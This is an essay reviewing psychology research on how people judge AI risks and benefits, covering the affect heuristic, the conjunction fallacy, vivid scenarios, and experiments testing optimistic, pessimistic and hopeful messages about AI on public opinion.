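Because public debate about AI concerns one technology, it is more useful to ask whether people who see more benefit in a given thing also see less risk in it. Here the relation is a good deal weaker. When Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each of their 23 items, it averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* (Watson, Zizzo and Fleming, 2016) reports a survey of 1,395 people in the United Kingdom about unlawful downloading. Those who saw more benefit in it saw less legal risk, with correlations of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books, so perceived benefit accounted for roughly 2 to 4 percent of the variation in perceived legal risk.

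### Does careful thinking help?

The results from the hurried students suggest that people separate risk from benefit better when they have time to think. Skagerlund and colleagues tested whether people who tend to think more reflectively also separate them better. They gave 41 students a set of mental tests, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Students who did better on these puzzles had a weaker inverse relation between their judgments of risk and benefit. Their scores had a correlation of 0.44 with an index on which higher values mean a weaker relation, and this fell to 0.32 after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

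The explanation is plausible, because someone who habitually checks their first answer has a chance to notice that they have reported how they feel about a thing instead of how dangerous it is. But 41 students is a very small sample, the researchers ran many tests, and the last result only just reached statistical significance.

A much larger study points the other way. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 Swedes about vaccines, pesticides, food additives and two uses of gene technology. They also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. The inverse relation was stronger among people high in need for cognition, whom they had expected to judge risk and benefit separately. For pesticides, harm and benefit to humans correlated at −0.39 among people high in need for cognition and at +0.42 among people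 low in it.

The average ratings suggest a mundane reason for the positive correlation. On an 11-point scale, people low in need for cognition gave average scores between 6.4 and 7.5 for every harm and every benefit, whatever the technology. People high in need for cognition gave vaccines 8.7 for benefit to humans and 4.4 for harm, and gave pesticides 6.0 for benefit and 7.6 for harm. People who pick similar numbers throughout a long questionnaire will produce a positive correlation without having thought about risk. So the study probably doesn't show that people who dislike thinking are better judges of risk. But people who enjoy thinking still showed the inverse pattern, which raises the possibility that some people reach it by reasoning.

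### Can the inverse relation be reasonable?

People abandon technologies that are both dangerous and useless. One defence of judging useful technologies to be safer relies on this, but abandonment should produce the opposite pattern. The technologies that remain are safe and useless, safe and useful, or dangerous and useful. Every dangerous one is useful, so risk and benefit rise together. With equal numbers of the three kinds, the correlation is +0.5. Finucane and colleagues make this argument, and it is why they find the inverse pattern in people's judgements suspicious.

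The filter is leaky, of course. Shops still sell cigarettes, and a list with enough cigarettes in it can have a true negative correlation.

Abandonment may nevertheless explain the one result in the replication that didn't fit, which was that the low-benefit texts didn't raise risk ratings. A technology in everyday use that isn't very useful probably isn't very dangerous either, or somebody would have put a stop to it. Readers might have sensed this, as Efendic and colleagues suggest. But people also put up with a lot of danger from things they find very useful, so learning that a technology is very useful should leave a reader's estimate of its risk unchanged or raise it slightly. The average reader of the high-benefit texts lowered it.

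A better defence of lowering risk ratings after hearing about benefits is that one feature sometimes produces both the benefit and the safety. An AI system that reliably does what its users want is more useful than an erratic one and will cause fewer accidents, so good news about its usefulness is also some evidence about accidents. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, since a reliable system is also more useful to a poisoner. Another defence is that some benefits consist of removing a danger. A reader of the nuclear text might reasonably have counted dependence on foreign oil as a risk to society and lowered their rating for that reason. Some of the 0.62 may reflect sound reasoning of this kind, but no one has measured how much.

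None of this gives much comfort about future AI systems, because nobody has yet had the chance to abandon the bad ones.

### How people rate AI

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements about AI in the next ten years, ranging from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity", for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. People who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts.

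The experts may judge risks and benefits more separately because they know more about AI. But the researchers found some of them through their own professional networks, and the experts were younger and far more often male than the public sample, so the gap could have other causes. In this calculation, each person's score is also an average over 15 statements, which strengthens the correlation for the same reason that averaging over 190 Swedes did.

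When Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 statements with one another, the gap between experts and the public disappeared. The correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.53 for experts and −0.52 for the public. Much of this correlation could reflect sound judgment, since an AI that destroys humanity would have no benefit. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of statements could also matter. Expert workshops helped draw up the list, and experts are unlikely to propose a future that is neither useful nor worrying. Leaving out such cases can create a negative correlation where none exists, an effect called Berkson's paradox.

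The format probably also encouraged gut reactions. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion paper on the German public, reports that people answered a single six-point question for each thing they rated. These answers also don't measure the chance of harm. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts gave "knows everything about me" a personal risk of 74 and "destroys humanity" only 31, presumably because they thought the second very unlikely. Using those scores to rank dangers by severity would therefore be badly misleading.

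Even so, people can see the same technology as both risky and useful. The German public rated self-driving cars as risky (+36) and useful (+22). *Misalignments in AI Perception* also reports that members of the public who considered the scenarios more likely saw more risk in them (a correlation of 0.21) and more benefit (0.14). These correlations are weak, but they are what we'd expect from people who believe that a more capable AI could do more good and more harm. Among the experts, considering the scenarios more likely was clearly correlated with seeing more benefit (0.40), but not clearly with seeing more risk.

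*LLMs for health* (2026), a study of health chatbots, gives another reason to doubt that a single feeling determines how people judge both benefits and risks. People who had used AI chatbots, and those who trusted institutions more, saw more benefits. People who were better educated, on the political left, or fond of questioning hospital specialists closely saw greater risks. If a single feeling produced both ratings, roughly the same traits should predict both.

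All of these AI surveys measured what people already thought, so they can't show that hearing about the benefits changed anyone's estimate of the risks. To test that, researchers have to give people something to read about the benefits.

### One reader's 10 percent

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and then learns that AI may cure cancer. He might respond in three ways. The numbers that follow are invented.

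He might judge the benefits and the risks separately. If he has heard only a company's promise, he is right to do so, and his estimate of the risk stays at 10 percent.

If he uses the affect heuristic, the news makes him like AI more, and that feeling lowers his estimate of catastrophe from 10 percent to, say, 7. The 7 is only an illustration. No experiment has measured how many percentage points a warm feeling takes off such an estimate, because the studies above used ratings. The drop changes his odds of catastrophe from 1:9 to about 2:27, which would make sense only if the news were about two-thirds as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. He has no reason to believe that talk of curing cancer is rarer in a world heading for catastrophe, and he would probably have found the question silly if someone had asked him directly.

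The third possibility is that he reasons about what AI would have to be able to do. His 10 percent might have come from two judgments, a 40 percent chance that somebody builds AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and a 25 percent chance that such an AI would cause one:

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

Suppose the news is solid, say a run of successful trials of drugs that an AI designed with little human help. He concludes that AI of the dangerous kind is nearer than he thought and raises the first figure to 60 percent:

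0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15

Good news about cancer has increased his estimate of catastrophe by half, though he is no gloomier about how people will handle the technology. His estimate could also fall for a good reason. If the trials included strong evidence that the AI kept to the limits its developers had set, he might cut the second figure from 25 to 15 percent, which would lower his estimate to 9 percent.

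A person can also reason and feel at the same time. Suppose the reader reasons his way up to 15 percent, and then his new liking for AI cuts the odds by a third, as it did when he went by feeling alone. He ends up at 10.5 percent. A researcher who asked him before and after would record almost no change and might conclude that the news had no effect on him, even though a sound inference raised his estimate before a warm feeling brought it most of the way back down. He is now less worried than his own reasoning justifies.

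## Does a vivid future seem more likely than a dull one?

A vivid future often does seem more likely than a dull one, but the effect is usually small, and it can disappear when people already have good reasons for what they believe. Vividness is how concrete, detailed and easy to picture a description is, which is separate from how pleasant it is. A description of a mass grave can be vivid and horrible, while "living standards will rise" is pleasant but hard to picture. The affect heuristic concerns pleasantness, so it predicts that a lovely scene will make AI seem safer and a grim one more dangerous. If vividness matters in its own right, it should make both scenes seem more likely.

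### Why a better story can be a less likely one

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told students about Linda, a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. The students ranked statements about her by probability. The great majority put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". They can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge probability by how well a description matches the picture in their heads. Adding feminism improves the match with Linda, although fewer women fit the longer description.

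Forecasts show the same pattern. In April 1982 the researchers asked 245 Canadian students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and on average they put it at 2.2 percent. The others put the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly at 3.1 percent on average. Experts also made the mistake of rating the more specific event as more likely. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, one group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47 percent.

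The plain forecasts may have been too low, rather than the detailed ones too high. Someone asked about a flood may not think of earthquakes as a cause, so a reminder of how one could happen is useful information. When Amodei explains how AI might speed up biology, some of the resulting increase in readers' confidence may be justified. The error is only in rating the whole story as more likely than one of its parts.

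Added detail misleads people in some stories and not in others. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people online to picture 100 women like Linda. Those asked how many were bank tellers answered 9.9 on average, and those asked how many were bank tellers and feminists answered 18.8, although feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers. The effect disappeared with a second character, a bohemian drifter called James. People guessed that 18.4 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists.

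People also make the error less often when they can see the parts side by side. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. The share fell to 25 percent when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that small payments for correct answers also reduce the errors, and that letting people consult one another reduces them dramatically. The evidence on payment is mixed, since 65 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's students made a similar mistake in a dice game with $25 at stake. Discussion looks more promising, but someone listening alone to a speech usually hears only the full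 story and has nobody to discuss its parts with.

In his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the lesson to futurism by inviting readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. Counting the details would be just as useful for predictions of doom.

### A utopia with five conditions

Suppose a speaker describes a day in 2045. Nobody dies of cancer, machines do the dull work and every family lives comfortably. For this day to arrive, five things have to happen:

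1. AI becomes as good at research as the best scientists.
2. It reliably does what people want.
3. Nobody uses it to cause a catastrophe.
4. Regulators and hospitals get the new treatments to patients.
5. Governments share the gains with people who lose their jobs.

A listener gives each condition an 80 percent chance. Each one seems likely, so the speech as a whole seems likely too. But if the conditions are independent, the chance of all five is

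0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The described future therefore has a 67 percent chance of not happening. This is hard to feel because no single failure is likely. The chance that governments fail to share the gains while everything else goes well is only 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8 percent. The utopia is four times as likely as that outcome, but it still probably won't happen. Tversky and Kahneman warned planners that a scenario makes a chain of likely steps look strong and hides the many unlikely ways a careful plan can fail.

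Independence is a simplification. Competent government would help with several of the conditions at once. Say there is an even chance of getting it, and that each condition has a 95 percent chance with it and 65 percent without. Each condition still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to 44 percent:

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.44

If the conditions conflicted, the figure could fall below 33 percent. For example, a race to meet the first condition sooner might make the second less likely.

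A sceptic can abuse this arithmetic, since any future looks hopeless when split into enough conditions. Ten conditions at 80 percent each give only 11 percent. The fair method is to ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones have already happened, and whether the same result could come about another way. If one country's regulator were slow, patients might travel to another. The calculation also applies only to the whole picture, so a listener who doubts that all five conditions will hold may still expect big advances against cancer.

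### Imagining something and then expecting it

A speaker who says "picture the last cancer ward closing" is asking the audience to imagine an outcome, and psychologists have tested whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win were more likely to predict one. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but imagining it didn't change the win–loss record they predicted. Students who also had to explain the imagined result made similar predictions to those who only imagined it, which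 suggests that how easily they could picture the result mattered more than having reasons for it.

If being easy to imagine makes a future seem more likely, a future that people struggle to picture should seem less likely after they try. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining an illness raised people's estimates of their own chance of catching it when the symptoms were easy to picture and lowered them when the symptoms were hard to picture. A speaker who asks an audience to imagine life after work may therefore make it seem less likely if they can picture little beyond free time.

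Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, separated vividness from pleasantness more directly. They had 30 students imagine happy, unhappy and neutral encounters with people they knew, then rate how plausible each one was on a five-point scale. Students rated happy encounters 2.47 after imagining them once that day and 2.81 after imagining them four times. Ratings for unhappy encounters rose from 2.27 to 2.77, while those for neutral ones barely changed. Repetition therefore made both happy and unhappy encounters seem more plausible, but only to about the level of neutral ones, which had started higher.

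Prior knowledge limits the effect. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) had 32 young adults repeatedly imagine everyday events that might happen in the coming month, such as a bike ride. Their mental images became more detailed, but their belief that an event would happen did not change when it clearly fitted their plans or clearly didn't. In a second experiment, belief rose for events people were unsure about. Most people are unsure about AI in 2045, so they may be easier to sway about that than about their own near-term plans. But a bike ride next month is very different from the future of an economy, and Carroll's election experiment is the closest of these to a public question.

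Absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation, has similar effects. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story about a child's murder in a shopping mall, and the most absorbed readers held beliefs closest to those the story implied. It made little difference whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction. Prior beliefs may explain part of this link, since people who already think malls are dangerous may find such a story more gripping.

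Persuasion researchers have long disagreed about whether vivid messages work better than plain ones. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, cite an earlier review that judged the effect "weak if existent at all". They pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 people and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. The effect on attitudes means that a typical reader of the vivid version would hold a more favourable attitude than about 62 percent of those who read the plain one. The true figure may be lower, because they had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant effect without giving the numbers. Most of the messages were also about subjects like products or health, and these results are for attitudes and intentions rather than judgments of how likely something is.

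### Which AI futures can people picture?

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Half were interviewed in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT's release. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a bad and a good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they really expected. The strength of this design is that it distinguishes the futures students can imagine from the ones they think likely.

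Students easily described bad futures, such as robot uprisings and machine dictatorships, and about a third used a film title as shorthand ("Like the Matrix!"). Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and close to the present, with better hospitals, robots that wash the dishes and homes that respond to spoken commands. Only a few students mentioned a hopeful film, and one of the films they named was *Elysium*, in which the rich live in orbit with machines that cure every disease while everyone else stays on a ruined Earth. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories to borrow from.

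Yet these students considered a dull future more likely than the ones they could picture best. Most thought the films exaggerated, or put such events 100 to 200 years away, and found helpful household robots more achievable. Several pointed out that a film needs conflict to attract an audience, which is a good reason to discount what it shows.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. This reverses the conjunction fallacy by treating a broad possibility as unlikely because one detailed version of it is. Even if the events of *Terminator* have a one-in-a-million chance of happening, AI could still be likely to do serious harm in some other way. Likewise, dismissing predictions of 150-year lifespans doesn't show that AI will do little for medicine.

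Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that sixty students in one city don't represent the public. Interviews also can't show that films caused the gap. Good futures may be harder to describe, because one failure can be enough to cause a disaster, whereas a good society needs many things to go right, and people disagree about what a good society would look like.

Vicsek and Pinter want the public to hear several competing positive visions, so that people can debate which future they want as well as which they fear. They recommend methods such as backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps it would require. That would bring out the conditions that speeches tend to skip. They also warn against visions that whitewash the agendas of technology firms. The students they interviewed already doubted the dystopias, so the interviews give much stronger support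 for adding utopias to widen people's choices than for adding them to correct people's estimates of risk.

### Do vivid messages change concern or action?

In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm from AI, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Every kind of story raised concern, but those about a victim raised it more, and readers rated them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future.

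This result is troubling for public reasoning, because statistics moved readers less than one person's suffering did, even though they are usually a better guide to the size of a danger. However, the researchers measured concern, and a reader can become more concerned because she now understands how bad a harm is, without thinking it any more likely. They also didn't test a story about a patient whom AI had saved. Telling one person's story would probably work in that case too, which would help a company as much as it helps its critics.

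A trial on climate change found much smaller effects. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, randomly assigned American parents to read a factual report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050, or one written as if by their own grown-up child. Each version described a future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050. They had no detectable effect on donations to a reforestation charity or on support for climate policy, where the estimated changes were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale.

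The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's, again on a seven-point scale. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result is only suggestive, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if vividness simply made a future seem more likely. One explanation is that the contrast between the two futures made the better one seem hard to reach. Another is that the letters weren't very vivid. Readers did not rate them as more vivid than the report, and the researchers measured vividness partly by asking whether the letter seemed realistic. The final sample of 1,654 also included only parents who had opened both scenarios, and fewer did so in the letter groups (515 and 480) than in the report group (659). The parents who opened both letters may have differed from those who did not.

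People might enjoy and believe in a utopia without acting on it. In a 1991 study, the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen and Thomas Wadden followed 25 obese women through a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those who had the rosiest daydreams about being slim lost less. In later experiments by Oettingen and Heather Kappes, people who had just indulged in positive fantasies had less energy, apparently because they had already enjoyed some of the success in their minds. These studies of personal goals suggest that a forecast, which sets expectations, and a vision, which invites fantasy, can have opposite effects on effort.

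Findings about dieters may not apply to voters, whose daydreams about the end of disease may matter little if scientists do the work. But safety rules, trials and fair distribution all need public pressure, and people who feel as if disease were already cured may not apply it. Oettingen recommends picturing the wish and then immediately picturing the main obstacle to it. The invented health minister in the first section did roughly this when she described Maya's illness and then the regulator that nobody had funded.

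## What happens in experiments when people read optimistic messages about AI?

People who read a short optimistic message about AI usually become more supportive of the particular use of AI it describes, and perhaps slightly less supportive of government action. Warnings often change their views more. This evidence is stronger than surveys of existing attitudes because participants were randomly assigned texts, which kept people who already liked AI from all ending up in one group. The evidence is limited, however, because the texts were rather bland and mostly about jobs or electricity, and none was nearly as long or vivid as Amodei's 2024 essay.

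### A politician's speech about jobs

The largest experiment on optimistic messages is about work. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election. About 3,300 read no speech, and the rest each read one of three speeches by an invented politician.

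The optimist told participants that automation and AI would raise productivity, create jobs and free workers for the creative part of their work, and promised not to let "misplaced fears" stop technological progress. The pessimist predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech contained both sets of predictions and both promises. All three speeches ended with the same hope for an economy "as humane as it is advanced". Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly to continue the survey.

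The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Of the people who had read nothing, 64 percent agreed. The table gives the effect of each speech in percentage points, compared with that group.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses when explaining why | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
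| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could easily be chance) |

The evidence for the 2.6-point drop is weak. The drop comes mostly from the Americans, whose support for intervention fell by 5.7 points. In Germany support fell by 2.4 points, which could be chance, and in Italy it did not fall at all. If the speech had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would still turn up about 3 times in 100 by the researchers' main method, which adjusts for factors such as age, education and occupation, and nearly 10 times in 100 in a simpler comparison without those adjustments. When Battiston and colleagues left out the 541 people who failed an attention check, the drop shrank to 1.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the pessimistic speech's effect grew to 7.8 points.

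The optimistic speech seems to have had a clearer effect on people's arguments than on their views about intervention. Respondents wrote down two reasons for or against intervention, and the share who gave pro-market reasons rose by 8.3 percentage points.

The change in demand for intervention came entirely from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs before they read the speech. The gloomier speeches mostly raised worries about job losses among people who had been optimistic. So the speeches pulled people towards the middle, the opposite of what critics of political rhetoric usually fear. We can't tell whether this made anyone's beliefs more accurate, because no one knows how many jobs AI will destroy.

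People who read the optimistic speech became slightly more willing to support constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and training, as did people who read the other two speeches. Optimism therefore did not turn readers against rules in general. The optimistic speech also raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points.

Battiston and colleagues asked for something like a risk estimate in only one survey question. Respondents estimated their percentage chance of losing their job to automation or AI within five years, and their answers did not differ significantly between groups. The speeches changed what people wanted from politicians more than how much danger they thought they were in.

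### Why did fewer people want to sign?

After the speeches, respondents could choose one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the speeches, or none. Among people who had read nothing, 45 percent chose a petition: 17 percent the pessimistic one, 16 percent the balanced one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

The optimistic speech reduced the share of people willing to sign any petition by 3.0 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the pessimistic petition, which lost 2.3 points. Support for the optimistic petition also fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. The speech therefore reduced active opposition without increasing active support, which would be enough for a company that mainly wants to avoid opposition.

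Both speeches may have reduced signing by leaving people less sure there was something to protest about. The fall in willingness to sign came from respondents who had no clear opinion at the start. Oettingen's finding that rosy fantasies reduce effort fits the optimistic speech's effect, but it is a less likely explanation because the balanced speech, which was not a fantasy, reduced signing even more. Pessimism about the petition itself may also have contributed. When asked later which petition would attract the most signatures, few people picked the optimistic one, and even those who had chosen it expected the others to do better.

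Roughly 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, about 3 percent, did so on the website. Of these, 52 percent signed the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers could not link the signatures to the speeches, so the experiment can't show whether optimism reduced real political action.

Between December 2024 and January 2025 they questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. Battiston and colleagues take this as a sign that such effects are short-lived, and note that Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government came in between. The follow-up is better evidence about the pessimistic speech than about the optimistic one. If the four groups were about equal, each had some 750 people, and the standard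 error of the difference between two groups was

√(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 750) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. A lasting effect of 6.7 points would probably have shown up. One of 2.6 points could have survived in full without anybody noticing.

### Good news about electricity

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a narrower kind of optimism on 2,142 Americans in 2025. Some read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050 and, combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power, help cut carbon emissions by up to 90 percent. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Half the texts attributed the information to a scientist and half to a news article. A control group read nothing.

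On a scale from −100 to +100, people in the control group rated AI's effect on the environment 8.5 on average. Readers of the good news rated it 20.5 points higher, and readers of the bad news 29.4 points lower. These are big effects, but the survey also asked readers what the text said about AI and the environment, so some of them may simply have repeated what it said.

People who read the good news supported government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points more than the control group, which is reasonable, since they had just learned that such systems could save energy. They were also 8.0 points more willing to buy a chatbot subscription, which is harder to justify, because efficient heating isn't evidence that a chatbot is useful. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that people put very different technologies into one category called AI. If they are right, a company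 that sells chatbots could benefit from enthusiasm about a drug discovered by a specialised biology program.

The good news had no clear effect on what people expected AI to do to humanity, to their work or to their own lives. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by 4.2 points, which could be chance. The bad news lowered expectations for humanity by 10.5 points and raised support for regulation by 5.4, although the second result is borderline. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the texts weren't comparable, because the good news was about buildings and the bad news was about AI in general. The results therefore don't show that bad news generally affects people's views more widely than good news.

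People who read either text felt less well informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by 4 to 5 points out of 100. This may be the healthiest effect in the study, because people who had heard only one side perhaps realised there was another.

The optimistic text also stated that AI alone saves 8 percent of energy and that the 90 percent cut in emissions depends on policy and clean power. Brodeur and colleagues didn't test a version without these conditions, so their results can't show whether readers noticed them.

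It made almost no difference whether the text credited a scientist or a journalist. But neither had an obvious financial interest in AI, so the speaker may still matter. A claim about energy from the head of an AI company might convince fewer people, or more if they admire him.

In another American experiment, people read an article about either the benefits or the risks of AI. The results also suggest that such articles can influence opinion about how AI will affect society.

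### Do some stories about AI distract people from others?

Critics of utopian rhetoric say it distracts people from the dangers of AI. Critics of extinction warnings similarly say that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The second claim has been tested better. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

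Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of introduction, about existential risks, present harms or benefits. A control group saw none. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. It has gaps because Hoes and Gilardi asked different questions in each round.

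| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (five-point scale) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (ten-point scale) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact if they happen (ten-point scale) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some would look true by luck. After the correction, only the February increase was clearly significant. The exception was in May, when the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42, as the critics predicted. That drop narrowly missed significance after the correction, but it did not recur in the June experiment, which had more American participants. People in the June experiment also thought present harms considerably more likely than existential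 ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

Ratings may not reveal distraction, though, because a person can give bias and extinction 8 out of 10 each, while newspapers, research funders and parliamentary committees have to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also mentions an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, which an online survey can't refute.

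The group most relevant to utopian rhetoric saw only headlines about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi include its average ratings in a chart, but their article concentrates on the headlines about existential risk, and its text gives no effect sizes for the benefit headlines. Their data are in a public archive, so anyone can compare this group with the control group to see whether reading five benefit headlines made people less worried about bias or extinction. That comparison would test the complaint against utopian rhetoric more directly than the speeches about jobs do.

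### Hope inside a warning

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared fearful and hopeful articles about AI in a survey of 1,200 Americans. All three articles warned that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misuse them or if they escape control. The fearful version described only the risks. The hopeful version then described promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope. A fourth group read no article.

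The fearful article caused the largest increases in people's estimates of the risk and in their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), it raised the share of people who rated the risk 7 from 2 to 9 percent, and cut the share who rated it 1 to a third of the control group's.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Roniger thinks the hopeful article did well because its readers found it more credible and were more likely to believe that regulation would work. Hope and fear both made people slightly more inclined to read and talk about the risks.

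She warns readers to treat the results cautiously, since it was her first study of this kind and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles may explain the results. The result on regulation is still plausible, because people have little reason to demand a safety measure they expect to fail.

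Roniger's study does not support utopian rhetoric, because its hopeful article told readers that AI could cause a catastrophe and that people are working on ways to prevent one. Hope gives those readers a reason to support the prevention efforts. A promise of abundance instead makes people hopeful about the technology itself, and the natural way to support that is to let the company continue its work. The optimistic politician in Battiston and colleagues' study made that sort of promise, and his readers wanted slightly less intervention. The two studies are broadly consistent if the effect of hope depends on what people become hopeful about.

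The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI policy, has compared warnings with one another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last with most groups.

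Trippenbach and colleagues rank warnings against other warnings, so one has to come last even if every message works. Their method therefore can't support their conclusion that existential risk is a poor subject for engaging the public. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk did change readers' minds about it, and so did Roniger's fearful article. Someone can find a warning about extinction convincing and still think that a message about their children's safety is a better reason to write to a politician.

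Three messages are also too few to judge a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, the middle of the scale. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that stating a tangible risk worked better than vivid storytelling. This doesn't really conflict with the success of the victims' stories in the previous section, because the earlier experiment measured concern and this one measured which slogans people preferred.

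None of the 18 messages promised a better future, so the test can't show whether a promise of abundance would be more effective than a warning about jobs. It also can't show whether a campaigner should answer such a promise with fear or a better promise.

### The missing experiment

Participants in these studies read each optimistic text once, and each text was at most a few paragraphs long. The speakers were an invented politician, an unnamed scientist or a news outlet. Real utopian rhetoric comes from famous people, often runs to thousands of words and reaches the same audience repeatedly. Brodeur and colleagues call for research on repeated exposure, on how long the effects last and on trust in particular institutions.

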